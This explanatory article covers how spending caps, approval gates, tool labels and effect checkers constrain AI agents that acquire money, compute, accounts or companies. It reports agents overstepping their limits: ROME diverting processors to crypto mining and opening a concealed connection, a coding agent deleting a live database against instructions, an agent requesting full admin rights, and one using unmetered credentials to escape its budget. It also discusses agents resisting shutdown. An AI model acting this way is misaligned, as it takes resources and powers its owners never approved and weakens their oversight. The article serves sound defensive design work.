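# Spending limits and approval rules for AI plans that acquire resources

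## Why steps that acquire resources are singled out

Spending limits and approval rules for AI plans control what money, computing power, accounts, hired workers and legal standing an AI system may obtain while it carries out a task. They matter for AI agents, which use a language model to act in the world by sending email, running code, placing orders or moving money. Software that only answers questions has little need of these controls. An agent with a broad task usually has to acquire some resources to finish it, and most of the time its user would be glad that it did. Designers of these controls treat steps that acquire resources differently from the rest of the plan because a mistake in one can make later mistakes larger.

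### Planners, plans and tool calls

A planner is the AI system that breaks a task into steps and chooses their order. These steps form a plan, and a subtask is any part of the plan that has its own result, such as finding a supplier. Nothing changes outside the model until a subtask leads to a tool call, a request in a fixed format that other software executes. *AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines a tool call as the name of a tool together with its arguments, the values the agent fills in, such as the payee and amount for a bank transfer. The same permitted tool can therefore make a harmless payment of $40 or one that breaks a $500 limit, so a list of allowed tools is not enough to enforce the limit.

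In the example used throughout this section, an owner tells a planner to run an online lamp shop for three months on $2,000. The planner proposes to buy $900 of stock and $400 of advertising, open an account to take card payments, rent a server for the website, hire a freelance photographer, sign a 12-month storage lease at $150 a month, and register a company. Stock, advertising and three months of storage come to $1,750, so the plan fits the budget if the server, the photographer and the registration fee cost no more than $250. But the lease commits somebody to $1,800, of which $1,350 falls due after the three months are over. The company and the payments account will also remain after the task ends unless somebody closes them.

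### Why more resources help with almost any goal

The owner asked for a lamp shop and didn't mention a company or a lease. Those are subgoals, which the planner pursues only because they help with something else. A narrow task ("order twenty lamps from this supplier") leaves little room for them. Running a shop is more open-ended, because there are many ways to do it, there is no obvious point at which the shop is doing well enough, and more cash, storage or staff will usually help.

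This observation is an instance of instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will find many of the same subgoals useful. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) names Omohundro (2008) and Bostrom (2012) as the idea's most prominent advocates, and lists acquiring resources, gaining information and keeping one's options open among the proposed subgoals. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) quotes Bostrom's version, which holds that achieving certain subgoals "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" for a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them.

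Thorstad argues that even if money would help with most goals, it does not follow that agents will pursue it. Thorstad has plenty of uses for money but would not rob a bank, even with no risk of getting caught, because the welfare of others, fairness and the rule of law also matter. An agent with several values may likewise leave a useful resource alone. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reports a related doubt from the philosopher Gallow, that picking an agent's desires at random would bias it toward certain choices but not guarantee them.

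These objections have most force against the claim that Thorstad is mainly attacking, that AI agents would seek power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. The case for spending controls depends on a much weaker claim, since the lamp-shop planner could sign the lease simply because storage is cheaper by the year. Thorstad's argument does affect how burdensome those controls should be. If agents usually weigh other considerations, most acquisitions in ordinary plans will be harmless, and each one that waits for a person's approval will delay the work. Some measurements suggest this, such as those in *SysAdmin* (2026), where a model judge flagged power-seeking in 1.82% of tasks.

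In at least one reported case, an agent took resources that its task did not call for. *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report on an agent called ROME, describes how Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the developers' training servers, including traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a break-in or a configuration error, but the training logs showed that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code. By the team's account, the agent had diverted graphics processors to mining and opened a concealed connection to an outside machine, though no prompt asked for either and the tasks did not require them. The team calls these "instrumental side effects" of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. Mining turns diverted computing power into money, and Axios' *This AI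 agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) describes cryptocurrency as a pathway for agents into the economy.

It is unclear whether ROME was pursuing anything. A reader in the LessWrong thread *sfv's shortform* suggested that the agent might have just installed a malicious software package. The concealed connection would be very useful to an outside attacker but almost useless to an agent already running inside Alibaba's cloud. This explanation is at least as plausible as the team's, so the case is weak evidence for instrumental convergence. It is better evidence about controls, because under either explanation the agent's own actions put computing power to a use that nobody had approved, and the first warning came from a firewall outside the model.

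### Consuming a resource and acquiring one

An acquisition step leaves the planner, or something it controls, able to do more than it could before. Paying $400 for an advertisement is not an acquisition step, because the money is gone and the planner has gained no new abilities after the advertisement runs.

Opening a credit line is the clearest example. Suppose the planner opens one for $5,000 in the shop's name. This may cost nothing that day, so software that adds up payments would record zero, but the planner can now spend $7,000 although the owner intended only $2,000. The advertising payment, by contrast, can cost the budget at most $400. (The advertisement might also mislead customers, but no spending limit would catch that.) The price of opening the credit line gives almost no indication of the possible loss, which depends on everything the planner might later do with the money.

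Acquisitions also build on one another. A registered company can sign leases, hire people and apply for credit in its own name, so registering one expands what the planner can do in many later steps. Anyone who reviewed those steps in the original plan judged them by what the planner could do before the registration.

*Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) treats acquiring resources as a matter of access control, the part of computer security that determines who may do what. It notes that a successful call to a provider can "create the means for later action". In one example, a task is allowed to spend $20 on a single isolated, read-only computer in the cloud. The payment is valid, the price is within budget, and the order matches the delivery, but the task receives an administrator's credential that can reach outside networks. Every check on the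 transaction passes because none of them examines what the purchased thing can do.

In another of their cases, which involves no money, an agent uses four aliases to enrol four free workers although the rules allow only one. They also consider a refund after which the credential keeps working, so the agent keeps the powers it gained even though its budget is restored. This is perhaps the clearest reason why a harmful acquisition is hard to contain. Undoing it means finding and shutting down both what the agent acquired and whatever it has since obtained with it.

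The line between consuming and acquiring is not always this clear. Buying the stock spends $900, but the lamps should sell for more than that. Hiring a photographer for one afternoon is close to consuming a service, while a standing contract is closer to acquiring staff.

### Drexler's open agency model

One way to weaken an AI's tendency to acquire resources is to avoid building a single system that holds the goal, makes the plan and carries it out. Eric Drexler's *The Open Agency Model* describes an alternative to the usual picture of advanced AI as a unitary agent whose goals and plans are internal and possibly secret. In an open agency, people give the goal as a prompt to several generative models, which return competing plans. Separate systems compare and criticize the plans to help with the choice. Agents with specific tasks then carry out the chosen plan in small steps, each with a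 schedule and a budget. Independent monitors check the results, and the plan is adjusted accordingly.

For the lamp shop, one model might draft three plans, and another would point out that the storage lease runs nine months past the end of the task. The owner would pick a plan without the lease, and a third system would buy advertising with a $400 budget and an end date. Drexler explicitly says that the separation is between roles, and that highly capable models could fill all of them.

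Drexler has held a version of this view since at least 2018, when his EA Global talk *Reframing superintelligence* described AI systems as performing services "in bounded time with bounded resources". In a later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he concedes that systems which persistently pursue unbounded goals would favour acquiring resources and might get round constraints to do so, but he argues that designers choose whether to build such systems. An assignment to finish on time and within budget rewards using less, which removes the reason to accumulate resources.

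That is convincing for the task of placing $400 of advertising, but less so for running the shop. The planner there is limited to three months and $2,000, but if it is to make as much profit as it can within those limits, a credit line still helps. A budget removes the motive to accumulate only if the planner cannot enlarge it. A reader replying to Drexler made a similar point about the system as a whole, warning of "immense optimization pressure for getting a larger budget" even if each component were mostly well behaved. Another reader answered that logs would expose any component that deceived people, and that people would then stop using it. This does not fully answer the worry, since the components of an organization can all request more money openly and honestly.

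Another objection in the replies concerned the limits themselves. Drexler lists time and budget constraints as a feature of open agencies, but the objector saw nothing to stop a developer from applying the same constraints, or human gatekeeping, to a single agent. This seems right, since a budget is a separate mechanism and whether it works has little to do with how many models the system uses. Drexler's arrangement does add a separate judge, so the system that proposed the lease doesn't decide whether the shop needs it. A single agent with a budget has no such judge unless somebody builds one outside it.

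### Instructions and external enforcement

The owner of the lamp shop could write "spend no more than $2,000" in the model's initial instructions, or load $2,000 onto a prepaid card that declines any payment larger than the remaining balance. The card is an example of external enforcement, a check that software outside the model makes and that holds regardless of the model's output or plans. It is also a cap, a limit on total use that stops further use once it is reached.

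Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, calls written limits "Pretty Please" enforcement. One of Baracaldo's examples is a coding agent that deleted a company's live database after being clearly told to change nothing. Millstone (2026), in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, observes that a prompt relies on "the same fallible reasoner" to interpret the task and to enforce its own limits. If the model misjudges what the shop needs, it can also misjudge whether the limit applies. Baracaldo still sees a use for written limits, because a planner given the budget can draw up a plan that fits it. Some rules, such as a ban on flattering users, are so vague that they can only be written instructions. Baracaldo recommends the hard check for more precise rules, such as a spending limit.

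Enforcement has to happen between the model's decision and its effect, a point that *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) calls the execution boundary. The paper cites a test of agents that reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting the two. Agents restrained only by a prompt made unauthorized calls at rates of 48.5% to 68.5%. Listing the permitted tools in the prompt lowered the rate to between 4% and 37%. The rate was zero when a filter outside the model removed the forbidden tools.

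Shang and colleagues found a similar gap with a newer model and with rules that a list of tools cannot express, such as limits on amounts. They had an attacker model write requests designed to provoke violations. When Claude Sonnet 5 acted as the agent without knowing the rules, it made a violating call in over 98% of these episodes. With the rules in its prompt, it did so in 13% to 15% of episodes, and it also refused about 9% of legitimate requests. Deliberate provocation makes these rates higher than they would be in ordinary use, although *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) found that agents exceeded what the user had authorized in 19.2% of runs. A written limit is worth having, but it is not enough where one bad call can empty an account.

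A language model that checks an agent's calls from outside can still miss violations. The guard model that Shang and colleagues trained let a violating call through in about 8% of the provoked episodes. They note that when a rule has been written as a complete executable check, a deployment can use that check directly. A spending limit is among the easiest rules to write this way, because the code only has to compare an amount with the limit. But the limit covers only the spending that passes through the check. In an experiment in *RSIGym* (2026), an agent found and used credentials for a service that its budget did not meter.

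External enforcement can also pause a step instead of refusing it. In Millstone's design, software at the boundary can hold an otherwise permitted call until it receives a decision from outside. A gate is a point where a step waits like this for a limit check or an approval. The approval is an authorization, a recorded decision by an entitled person that a stated step may go ahead within stated bounds.

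The prepaid card would stop the lamp-shop planner from overspending on stock and advertising, but it would not stop the planner from opening a free payments account. It would also let through the first $150 of the storage lease, because the card's software compares a payment with a balance and has no information about the other eleven months.

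## Deciding which steps count as acquisition

A gate can hold an acquisition step only if something first identifies it as one. A step counts as acquisition if it leaves the planner, or something the planner controls, able to do more than before, whatever the planner intended. Something the planner controls could be a company, a hired worker or another AI agent that takes its orders. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) observes that tools that do the same job often differ in authority, scope, persistence or access to data. A step that adds any of these increases what the planner can do.

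### Hard cases

Opening a free account counts as acquisition. The lamp shop may pay nothing to open an account with a payment company, but the account lets the planner accept payments from strangers. Zhu and Wang similarly exclude ordinary software installation from their rules unless it creates an external account, a credential or some other new resource at a provider.

Renting a server for a year also counts as acquisition. Running the shop's website consumes part of the rental, but the server can also run other programs, and nine of the twelve months remain after the task ends. A one-month rental is also an acquisition, but a smaller one.

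A planner that buys a list of 5,000 customer addresses gains power as well as information, because it can now write to those customers. A list is also harder to give back than a server, because deleting the file achieves little if the model has already read it into its context, the text that it works from. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) proposes a permission system that allows for this. The system marks any session that has held sensitive data and keeps the mark until the context is gone, even if the permission to read the data lapses sooner.

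If the lamps go back to the supplier, it seems more sensible to treat the $900 refund as a return to the planner's old position than as an acquisition. A literal reading of the definition would count every refund, because each one gives the planner more money to spend. A refund should count if the planner keeps what it bought, as in Zhu and Wang's case of the credential that still works after being refunded, because the planner then has both the money and the item. Their design therefore records payment, delivery and authority separately, so that one purchase can be both "refunded" and "active".

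Whether sales revenue counts as acquisition depends on who can spend it. Selling a lamp gives the planner no new resources if the customer's payment goes to an account that only the owner can draw on. But if the planner can spend the proceeds, each sale raises its funds further above the $2,000 the owner intended. Requiring approval for every sale would be unreasonable, so the review should focus on the earlier step that gave the planner access to the proceeds.

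In the last case, a tool returns a password nobody asked for, such as when the planner queries a supplier's system for a delivery date and the reply includes an administrator's login. This is an acquisition even though the planner only read data, and inspecting the request could not have predicted it. The definition therefore has to cover what a step returns as well as what the planner requested.

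### Labels on tools

A flag marks a step as an acquisition so that software outside the model holds it at a gate. The simplest place to attach the flag is the tool, because someone can label "open account" once and the label applies to every later call.

The Model Context Protocol already has labels of this kind, but none of them marks acquisition. A post by the project (Model Context Protocol, 2026) describes four, which indicate whether a tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether the tool deals with the outside world. The second is misleading here because it separates destructive changes from additive ones, and the project advises developers to mark additive tools as non-destructive. A tool that opens accounts would therefore be correctly labeled non-destructive, the milder class, even though it acquires something.

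By default, the protocol treats an unlabelled tool as one that may change things, destroy things and interact with outside systems. Many developers supply no labels, so a gate that strictly followed this cautious default would hold many harmless calls. Developers can also supply false labels, which is why the project calls all four labels "hints" and tells client software not to trust them unless they come from a trusted server.

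Honest developers also get tool descriptions wrong. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, compared 19,200 tool descriptions from 2,214 servers with the code behind them and found a mismatch in 9.93%. One example is a weather tool that also stores each query and updates a profile of the user. Most mismatches were less worrying, since the most common problem was a description that overstated what the code could do. The detector was built on a language model, so the figure is an estimate. Even a small share of undeclared effects matters if a gate relies only on tool descriptions.

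A finer label can apply to an operation on a particular resource. Amazon's cloud service, for example, classifies every operation as listing, reading, tagging, writing or managing permissions. Parkinson and colleagues suggest weighting such classes, with 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering, and then multiplying the weight according to what the agent already holds. For example, they forbid a session from combining untrusted input, sensitive data and a channel for acting on the outside world. The weight is multiplied by 1.5 if the agent's session has one of the three and by 3 if it has two, and the system refuses the third.

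This untested proposal addresses a weakness of labelling tools one at a time, since two permissions that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. Its weights measure what an operation can change, so reading a mailing list would start with the same weight as reading a lamp catalogue, although the multiplier would rise once the session held sensitive data.

### Rules on a call's arguments

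Rules that check a tool call's arguments can distinguish a purchase of light bulbs from a year's lease, even when both go through the same payment tool. A rule might hold for approval any contract that runs longer than the task, or any request for an administrator's role. Zhu and Wang give an example from Amazon's cloud, where an agent can have permission to start a server without permission to attach a particular identity to it.

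*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an incident that such a rule would probably have caught. Someone asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to set up read-only access to billing, and it requested a role with full administrative control of the account. The request included the role's name, which a fixed rule could have compared with a list.

Argument rules fail when the arguments don't contain the important fact. The same command for uploading code can be routine if the destination is private or a leak if it is public, so Anthropic had to make its checker look up the destination's status. An argument can also be an entire program, so a rule that allows a scripting language to run allows any script written in it, including one that opens ten accounts. A provider may also return more than was requested, as when Zhu and Wang's read-only computer came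 with an administrator's credential.

False alarms come mostly from crude thresholds. A rule that holds every payment above $500 will stop a $900 order of lamps, even though the order gives the planner little beyond the lamps themselves.

### Assessing the effect

A third approach is to judge what a call would do. Claude Code's "auto mode" works this way, although it looks for dangerous actions in general rather than acquisitions in particular. A second model examines each action that simpler rules have not cleared. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that if the agent writes a script and then runs it, this second model evaluates the script's contents rather than the innocuous command that starts it.

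Anthropic tested the checker on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. It let 17% of them through and blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses the company examined, the checker had identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had consented to. This is fairly encouraging for a flag, which only has to detect the effect and can leave consent to the gate. In a later, larger test on planted commands, the checker blocked 937 of 1,053, or 89%. Those commands were clearly dangerous, but a free account or a storage lease doesn't look dangerous, so accuracy on acquisitions could well be lower.

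Any assessment made before the call is a prediction. Zhu and Wang instead wait until the provider has delivered the resource, hold it where the agent cannot use it, and work out from the provider's records what the resource can do. If the records are missing or ambiguous, the resource stays locked. Their prototype rejected all 40 unsafe sequences in its test set and accepted all 20 harmless ones, but the designers had specified these cases in advance. The approach also needs an adapter for every provider, and it works only where something can intercept the delivery before it reaches the agent. If it covers the supplier's system, it could catch the unrequested password before the planner reads it, which no other approach described here could do. Labels might one day help with such cases too, since the Model Context Protocol project is considering adding them to tools' responses.

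### Why the planner's own description is the weakest basis

Checking each step's tool label and arguments is a more reliable way to identify acquisitions than letting the planner declare them, though it takes more work. Someone outside the task normally assigns the label, and the software acts on the arguments. The software doesn't act on the planner's declaration, which comes from the same model whose judgement the gate is supposed to check.

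This can go wrong even if the planner doesn't lie. It could describe the lamp shop's lease as "storage for stock", which is true but leaves out the nine surplus months. The planner may also be mistaken. Anthropic's list of reasons for dangerous actions includes honest mistakes, such as an agent believing that a shared resource exists only for testing. And a model normally chooses tools from their descriptions without seeing the code, so the errors that Shi and colleagues measured carry over into the planner's account.

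Anthropic removes the agent's messages before the checker examines an action, so that the agent cannot talk the checker into a bad decision. When the company put back both those messages and the results of tool calls, the checker did worse on the test set of overstepping agents, though the comparison doesn't show how much of the decline came from the messages. Giving the checker only the tool calls, without even the user's requests, produced the fewest misses but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for, which is a reason to keep the requests.

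When several agents work together, it is easy to lose track of whether the owner or an agent chose a purchase. An agent that receives work from another agent gets its instructions where a user's request would normally be, so a planner's description of a purchase can look like the owner's order. Anthropic therefore runs its check when one agent delegates work to another, while it is still clear that an agent made the choice.

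The planner's description of a step can still safely add a flag, but it should never remove one. If the description includes creating a new account, for example, there is little reason to doubt it.

### The attainable-utility penalty

The methods so far sort steps into two groups, whereas *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019; final version 2020) proposed a measure of degree. To stop an agent with a badly specified goal from doing lasting damage, the paper suggested penalising any action that greatly changes how well the agent could pursue other goals.

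The designer chooses a set of auxiliary goals, which need not have anything to do with the task. For each goal *i*, let Q*ᵢ*(*s*, *a*) be the most that the agent could expect to achieve on that goal if it took action *a* in situation *s* and then did its best. Let ∅ stand for doing nothing. The penalty is

Penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σ*ᵢ* |Q*ᵢ*(*s*, *a*) − Q*ᵢ*(*s*, ∅)|

or, in words, the sum over all the auxiliary goals of the absolute change compared with doing nothing.

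Suppose the auxiliary goals for the lamp-shop planner are running a bakery, publishing a newspaper and furnishing a guesthouse, and that the values it could achieve if it does nothing are 2, 3 and 4. A credit line helps with all three goals and raises the values to 6, 7 and 8, so its penalty is 4 + 4 + 4 = 12. A delivery of lamps helps only with the guesthouse, raising that value from 4 to 5, so its penalty is 1. The measure separates the two steps without a list of suspicious tools because a general-purpose resource helps with almost every goal, while a lamp helps with very few.

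The agent then maximises its ordinary reward minus λ times the penalty, where λ sets how cautious the agent is. Turner and colleagues first divide the penalty by a scale, such as the total value attainable by doing nothing, which here is 2 + 3 + 4 = 9. With their default λ of 0.67, the credit line reduces the agent's reward by about 0.89 and the lamps reduce it by about 0.07. In most of their experiments, the agent received a reward of 1 for completing the task.

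The penalty uses the absolute change, so it counts gains as well as losses. Turner and colleagues include gains because an agent that expects people to switch it off could achieve more on nearly every goal by preventing the shutdown, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage that. But counting both means that the penalty measures impact in general. If paying for the lamps lowered the first two values by 0.5 each, the stock would score 2 instead of 1, although the extra point reflects money lost. A designer who wanted to flag only acquisition could add up just the increases.

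A more serious problem is that "doing nothing" lasts for only one step, after which the calculation assumes that the agent does its best. If the bank would offer the same credit line tomorrow, a planner that does nothing today can open it then, so the two sets of values are almost equal and the penalty nearly vanishes. The score of 12 is right only if the offer lapses. Turner and colleagues describe the same fault in an example where the agent has two steps to disable an off-switch. Disabling it at the first step incurs a penalty of 1, whereas a comparison with actually being shut down would give 250 at their default settings. They address this by comparing longer stretches of inaction. This works for the switch because the opportunity to disable it passes, but it wouldn't help with a credit line that stays on offer indefinitely.

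The experiments used five small grid worlds, where an agent had to reach a square without, for example, pushing a crate into a corner where it would be stuck. As few as five randomly generated auxiliary goals were enough to make the agent cautious. The version that learned purely by trial and error failed the off-switch test because of the timing fault. A computer can calculate the attainable values by brute force in a grid world, but nobody can do this for a lamp shop.

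*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) revisits the method as part of a wider treatment of power-seeking agents. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) keeps the form of the penalty but replaces the exact computed values with scores from any set of evaluators, including other language models.

Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, measure a related quantity called empowerment, which is the amount of information that an agent's actions carry about its future situation. An agent with few options has very little. They estimated empowerment from text transcripts, and in two simple games the estimates followed the true values closely, with rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94. They offer it as a measure of general capability. It would have drawbacks as an acquisition flag, since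 estimating it in the games took 800 recorded runs, while a step such as registering a company happens only once. Turner and colleagues had also considered empowerment and objected that it depends too much on how the designer encodes the agent's actions.

### What no algorithm can decide in general

A harder question for an owner is whether opening the payments account could ever lead, through any series of later steps, to the planner borrowing money in the company's name. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) proved that no algorithm can answer every question of this kind.

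Their model is a table with a row for every subject (anything that can act, such as a running program) and a column for every object. Each cell lists the subject's rights over the object. Commands change the table. A command checks that certain rights are present, then performs a few basic operations, such as entering a right, deleting one or creating a subject. A right "leaks" when a command enters it in a cell that did not already contain it. The safety question is whether any sequence of commands, starting from the present table, can leak a particular right.

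The proof builds a permission system that simulates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory. A chain of subjects represents the machine's tape, rights represent the symbols on it, and creating a new subject lengthens it. One chosen right leaks exactly when the machine reaches its final state. Since no algorithm can determine for every Turing machine whether it will reach that state, no algorithm can determine for every permission system whether a given right can leak.

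Flags are still possible despite this result. Harrison and colleagues note that it is easy to check whether a given command leaks a right from a given table, and a flag only has to do that. The theorem rules out a general method for tracing all the later consequences. It doesn't rule out answers about particular systems, and the paper gives two restricted classes of systems for which an algorithm always works.

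In the first class, each command performs a single basic operation. Registering a company doesn't fit, because it both creates the company and gives the planner control of it, and according to the paper this class is not very realistic. The second class has no commands that create anything. Safety is then decidable but "PSPACE-complete", meaning it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, and the time needed probably grows exponentially with the size of the table. Narrower designs can be much faster to check. The textbook chapter *Foundational Results* notes that in the same year Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a specific system whose security an algorithm can decide in time proportional to the system's size.

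Franco and Gershenson (2026) prove a similar result for AI agents that can run programs in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*. They imagine an agent that runs a harmless program and, if that program ever finishes, runs a dangerous one. Predicting whether this agent is safe means predicting whether the first program finishes, which no algorithm can do in general. With limits on memory and running time, the question becomes decidable, but it is again PSPACE-complete. They also show that agents that are safe separately can be unsafe together, so approving each hired agent individually does not show that the group is safe.

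For the lamp shop, steps that create new accounts, companies or agents deserve special attention because they are equivalent to adding rows to the table. If every such step needs approval, the set of subjects and objects stays fixed between approvals, and it is possible, at least in principle, to determine what the planner could reach within that set. Zhu and Wang accept a similar restriction, covering only kinds of acquisition that somebody has registered in advance and whose rules a computer can always finish checking.

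### Sorting the lamp shop's steps

The table below applies four of the methods to the lamp shop's plan. It assumes the owner has labelled the tools for opening accounts, renting servers and registering companies, but not the general tools for paying suppliers and signing their contracts. The argument rule holds any payment above $500 and any term longer than three months. The server's contract runs month to month. The penalty column gives rough sizes and assumes each opportunity lapses if the planner does nothing.

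| Step | Tool label | Argument rule | Effect assessment | Attainable-utility penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $900 of stock | No flag | Flag | No flag | Low |
| $400 of advertising | No flag | No flag | No flag | Low, from money spent |
| Free payments account | Flag | No flag | Flag | High if the planner can spend the proceeds |
| Monthly server | Flag | No flag | Flag | Medium |
| Photographer for an afternoon | No flag | No flag | No flag | Low |
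| 12-month storage lease | No flag | Flag | Flag | High, from both storage gained and money owed |
| Company registration | Flag | No flag | Flag | High |

The tool label and the argument rule give different results for five of the seven steps. The label misses the lease, which goes through a general contract tool, and the argument rule misses any acquisition that costs little and has no long term, including the company. Holding a step when either check flags it would catch all four acquisitions but would also flag the stock by mistake. Both checks are simple code, so this is a reasonable first filter, and an effect assessment could then clear the stock.

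The effect column looks best partly because it assumes a competent assessor with all the facts. The assessor would need to know whether the photographer's contract ends that afternoon or renews automatically, and who can spend the money when the lamps sell.

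## Hard limits on money and compute

A cap counts what every step uses, so it works even if steps are sorted incorrectly. A $900 order of lamps and a $900 deposit on a warehouse each take $900 from the lamp shop's $2,000, whether or not any software has flagged the deposit as an acquisition. A cap is therefore a good backstop when flags miss something, as long as it actually stops the spending. *Amazon's $1.8m Claude blunder shows AI's runaway costs* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon spent $1.8 million on a job for the AI model Claude that overran its budget by 860% and then failed. The budget must have been a little under $200,000, and it clearly didn't stop the spending.

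### Reserving money before spending it

A spending cap can fail when two steps run at once if the system checks each payment against the money left and subtracts it only after paying. Suppose $1,300 of the lamp shop's budget is left and two agents each try to order $900 of lamps. If both check the balance before either has paid, both orders go ahead and the shop overspends by $500.

A reservation prevents this. It is an amount that the software sets aside before a step starts, so that no other step can spend it. A step may proceed only if

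spent + reserved + requested ≤ cap

Say the planner has paid $400 for advertising and $300 for two months of storage, and the software is holding $250 for the server, the photographer and the registration fee. With $700 spent and $250 reserved, $1,050 of the $2,000 remains. A request for stock then goes through these stages:

1. The software estimates the most that the order could cost, here $900 including delivery.
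2. It checks that 700 + 250 + 900 = 1,850 is no more than 2,000 and reserves the $900. No other request can come between the check and the reservation.
3. The planner places the order.
4. The supplier charges $880, and the software settles the order by recording that amount as spent.
5. The software releases the other $20, which leaves $170 free.
6. It refuses any later request for more than $170, and once nothing is left it refuses every request.

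The estimate has to be the most the order could cost. If the supplier charged $1,200 against the $900 reservation, the total would reach $2,150. The payment itself should therefore be limited to $900, for example by using a card that declines any larger charge. A server billed by the hour has no fixed final cost, but the software can reserve the price of a set number of hours and shut the server down when they run out.

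Orders that fail halfway are harder to handle. If the connection drops just after the planner places an order, the software can't determine whether the supplier has taken the money. Releasing the $900 might let the planner spend it twice, but holding it forever would leave the shop short of funds. It is safer to keep the reservation until the bank's or the supplier's records show whether the payment went through.

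The cap also has to be a number that only the owner can change. If the software uses the shop's account balance as the cap, a $5,000 credit line or a good month of lamp sales will raise it without anyone deciding to.

### Limits per payment, per month and in total

A limit on each payment catches single large mistakes, such as an extra zero on an order, but doesn't limit the total. With a $200 limit per payment and no other control, 50 payments of $199 add up to $9,950, almost five times what the owner intended to spend. This can happen even if the planner isn't deliberately splitting purchases, because a shop makes many small payments anyway.

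The storage lease would pass the same limit if the software counted only the $150 monthly payment, so the software should reserve the full $1,800 at signing. The lease would then exceed the $1,050 left, and the software would refuse it. On the first day of the task, the software would accept the lease, but the planner couldn't buy its stock with the remaining $200, so the full cost would at least be obvious early. If a contract allows cancellation for a fee, it is fairer to reserve the payments up to the earliest exit plus the fee.

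A monthly limit restricts how fast a planner can spend. At $650 a month, a planner that goes wrong in its first week can lose no more than $650 before the month ends. But the same limit blocks the $900 order of stock, and it renews every month, so a planner that nobody switches off gets another $650 in the fourth month. The planner can also spend $1,300 in two days, the last day of one month and the first of the next.

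A limit on total spending caps the loss. For the lamp shop, a $2,000 total that counts the full amount of each commitment would provide most of the protection, but a planner could still lose all of it in an hour. Adding a daily limit of about $1,000 would give the owner some time to notice a problem without blocking the stock purchase.

Any of these limits can fail if it applies to one account and the planner can open another. Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report from Google Cloud's security consultants, describes attackers who automatically register accounts and pool them to get around billing limits on commercial AI services.

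### Budgets for sub-agents

A planner often passes parts of its task to other agents. Suppose a planner with a $2,000 limit gives $400 to an advertising agent and $900 to a purchasing agent. If the software sets a limit for each agent without reducing the planner's, the three can spend $3,300 between them. The software must subtract whatever the planner gives to other agents from the planner's own limit, which in this case leaves it $700.

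Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, build a formal framework around this rule. They compared eight widely used toolkits for building agents and found that all of them could limit an agent's running time and its number of rounds, but none had cost budgets or a rule to keep the children's allowances within the parent's. Their contract has seven parts, written

C = (I, O, S, R, T, Φ, Ψ)

For the advertising agent, the input I might be photographs and prices, and the required output O might be a list of advertisements placed. S is the set of tools and skills that the agent may use. R sets an amount for each resource, say $400 and 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write, which providers charge for). T gives a starting time and a duration. Φ lists the conditions for success, with a weight for each, and Ψ lists the events that end the contract regardless of success,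 such as cancellation by the owner.

The contract limits each resource separately. If *cᵢ* is the agent's use of resource *i* so far and *bᵢ* is its budget, then *cᵢ* ≤ *bᵢ* must hold for every *i*, so an agent with $300 left but no tokens has to stop. An agent that has used exactly its budget meets both this condition and the one for a violation, so implementers have to choose which applies. A contract starts as a draft, becomes active when the software reserves its resources, and ends as fulfilled, violated, expired or terminated. This single definite ending determines when the software releases what is left.

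For a group of agents, Ye and Tan add a conservation law. For each resource *r*, with a total budget B⁽ʳ⁾ and use *cⱼ*⁽ʳ⁾ by agent *j*,

Σ*ⱼ* *cⱼ*⁽ʳ⁾ ≤ B⁽ʳ⁾

They suggest holding back 10% to 15% for unexpected costs and dividing the rest among the agents equally, by the estimated difficulty of each job, or by negotiation. Any money an agent doesn't spend goes into a common pool. If the lamp-shop planner holds back $200 and the purchasing agent spends $20 less than its allowance, the other agents can draw on $220.

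The largest reduction in token use in Ye and Tan's four experiments came from a pair of agents, one writing code and the other testing it and asking for revisions. The pair attempted each of 70 programming problems twice, once with a contract and once without. The contract gave the pair 50,000 tokens, at most three rounds and regular updates on how much it had used. Without the contract, the pair had no token limit and up to six rounds. The contract cut average use by 90%, from 34,606 tokens to 3,461, and reduced the variance in use by a factor of 525. The pair solved 37 problems with the contract and 42 without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

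The token limit can't have produced this saving. If even one of the 70 runs had reached 50,000 tokens, the variance would have been about three times the figure that Ye and Tan report. The saving must have come from the tighter limits on rounds and model calls, or from the updates. This is useful to know because limits on rounds are easy to add, but the experiment is weak evidence about token limits.

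Another experiment tested the conservation law on 50 research topics, with a researcher, an analyst and a report writer sharing up to 100,000 tokens on each. Ye and Tan found no violations, although in one run an agent with an allowance of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the monitor halted it. The software enforced the law by checking, when it handed out the allowances, that they added up to no more than the total, which doesn't guarantee that each agent keeps to its share. The quality of the reports also varied less with contracts, but most of that difference came from a single disastrous run without a contract.

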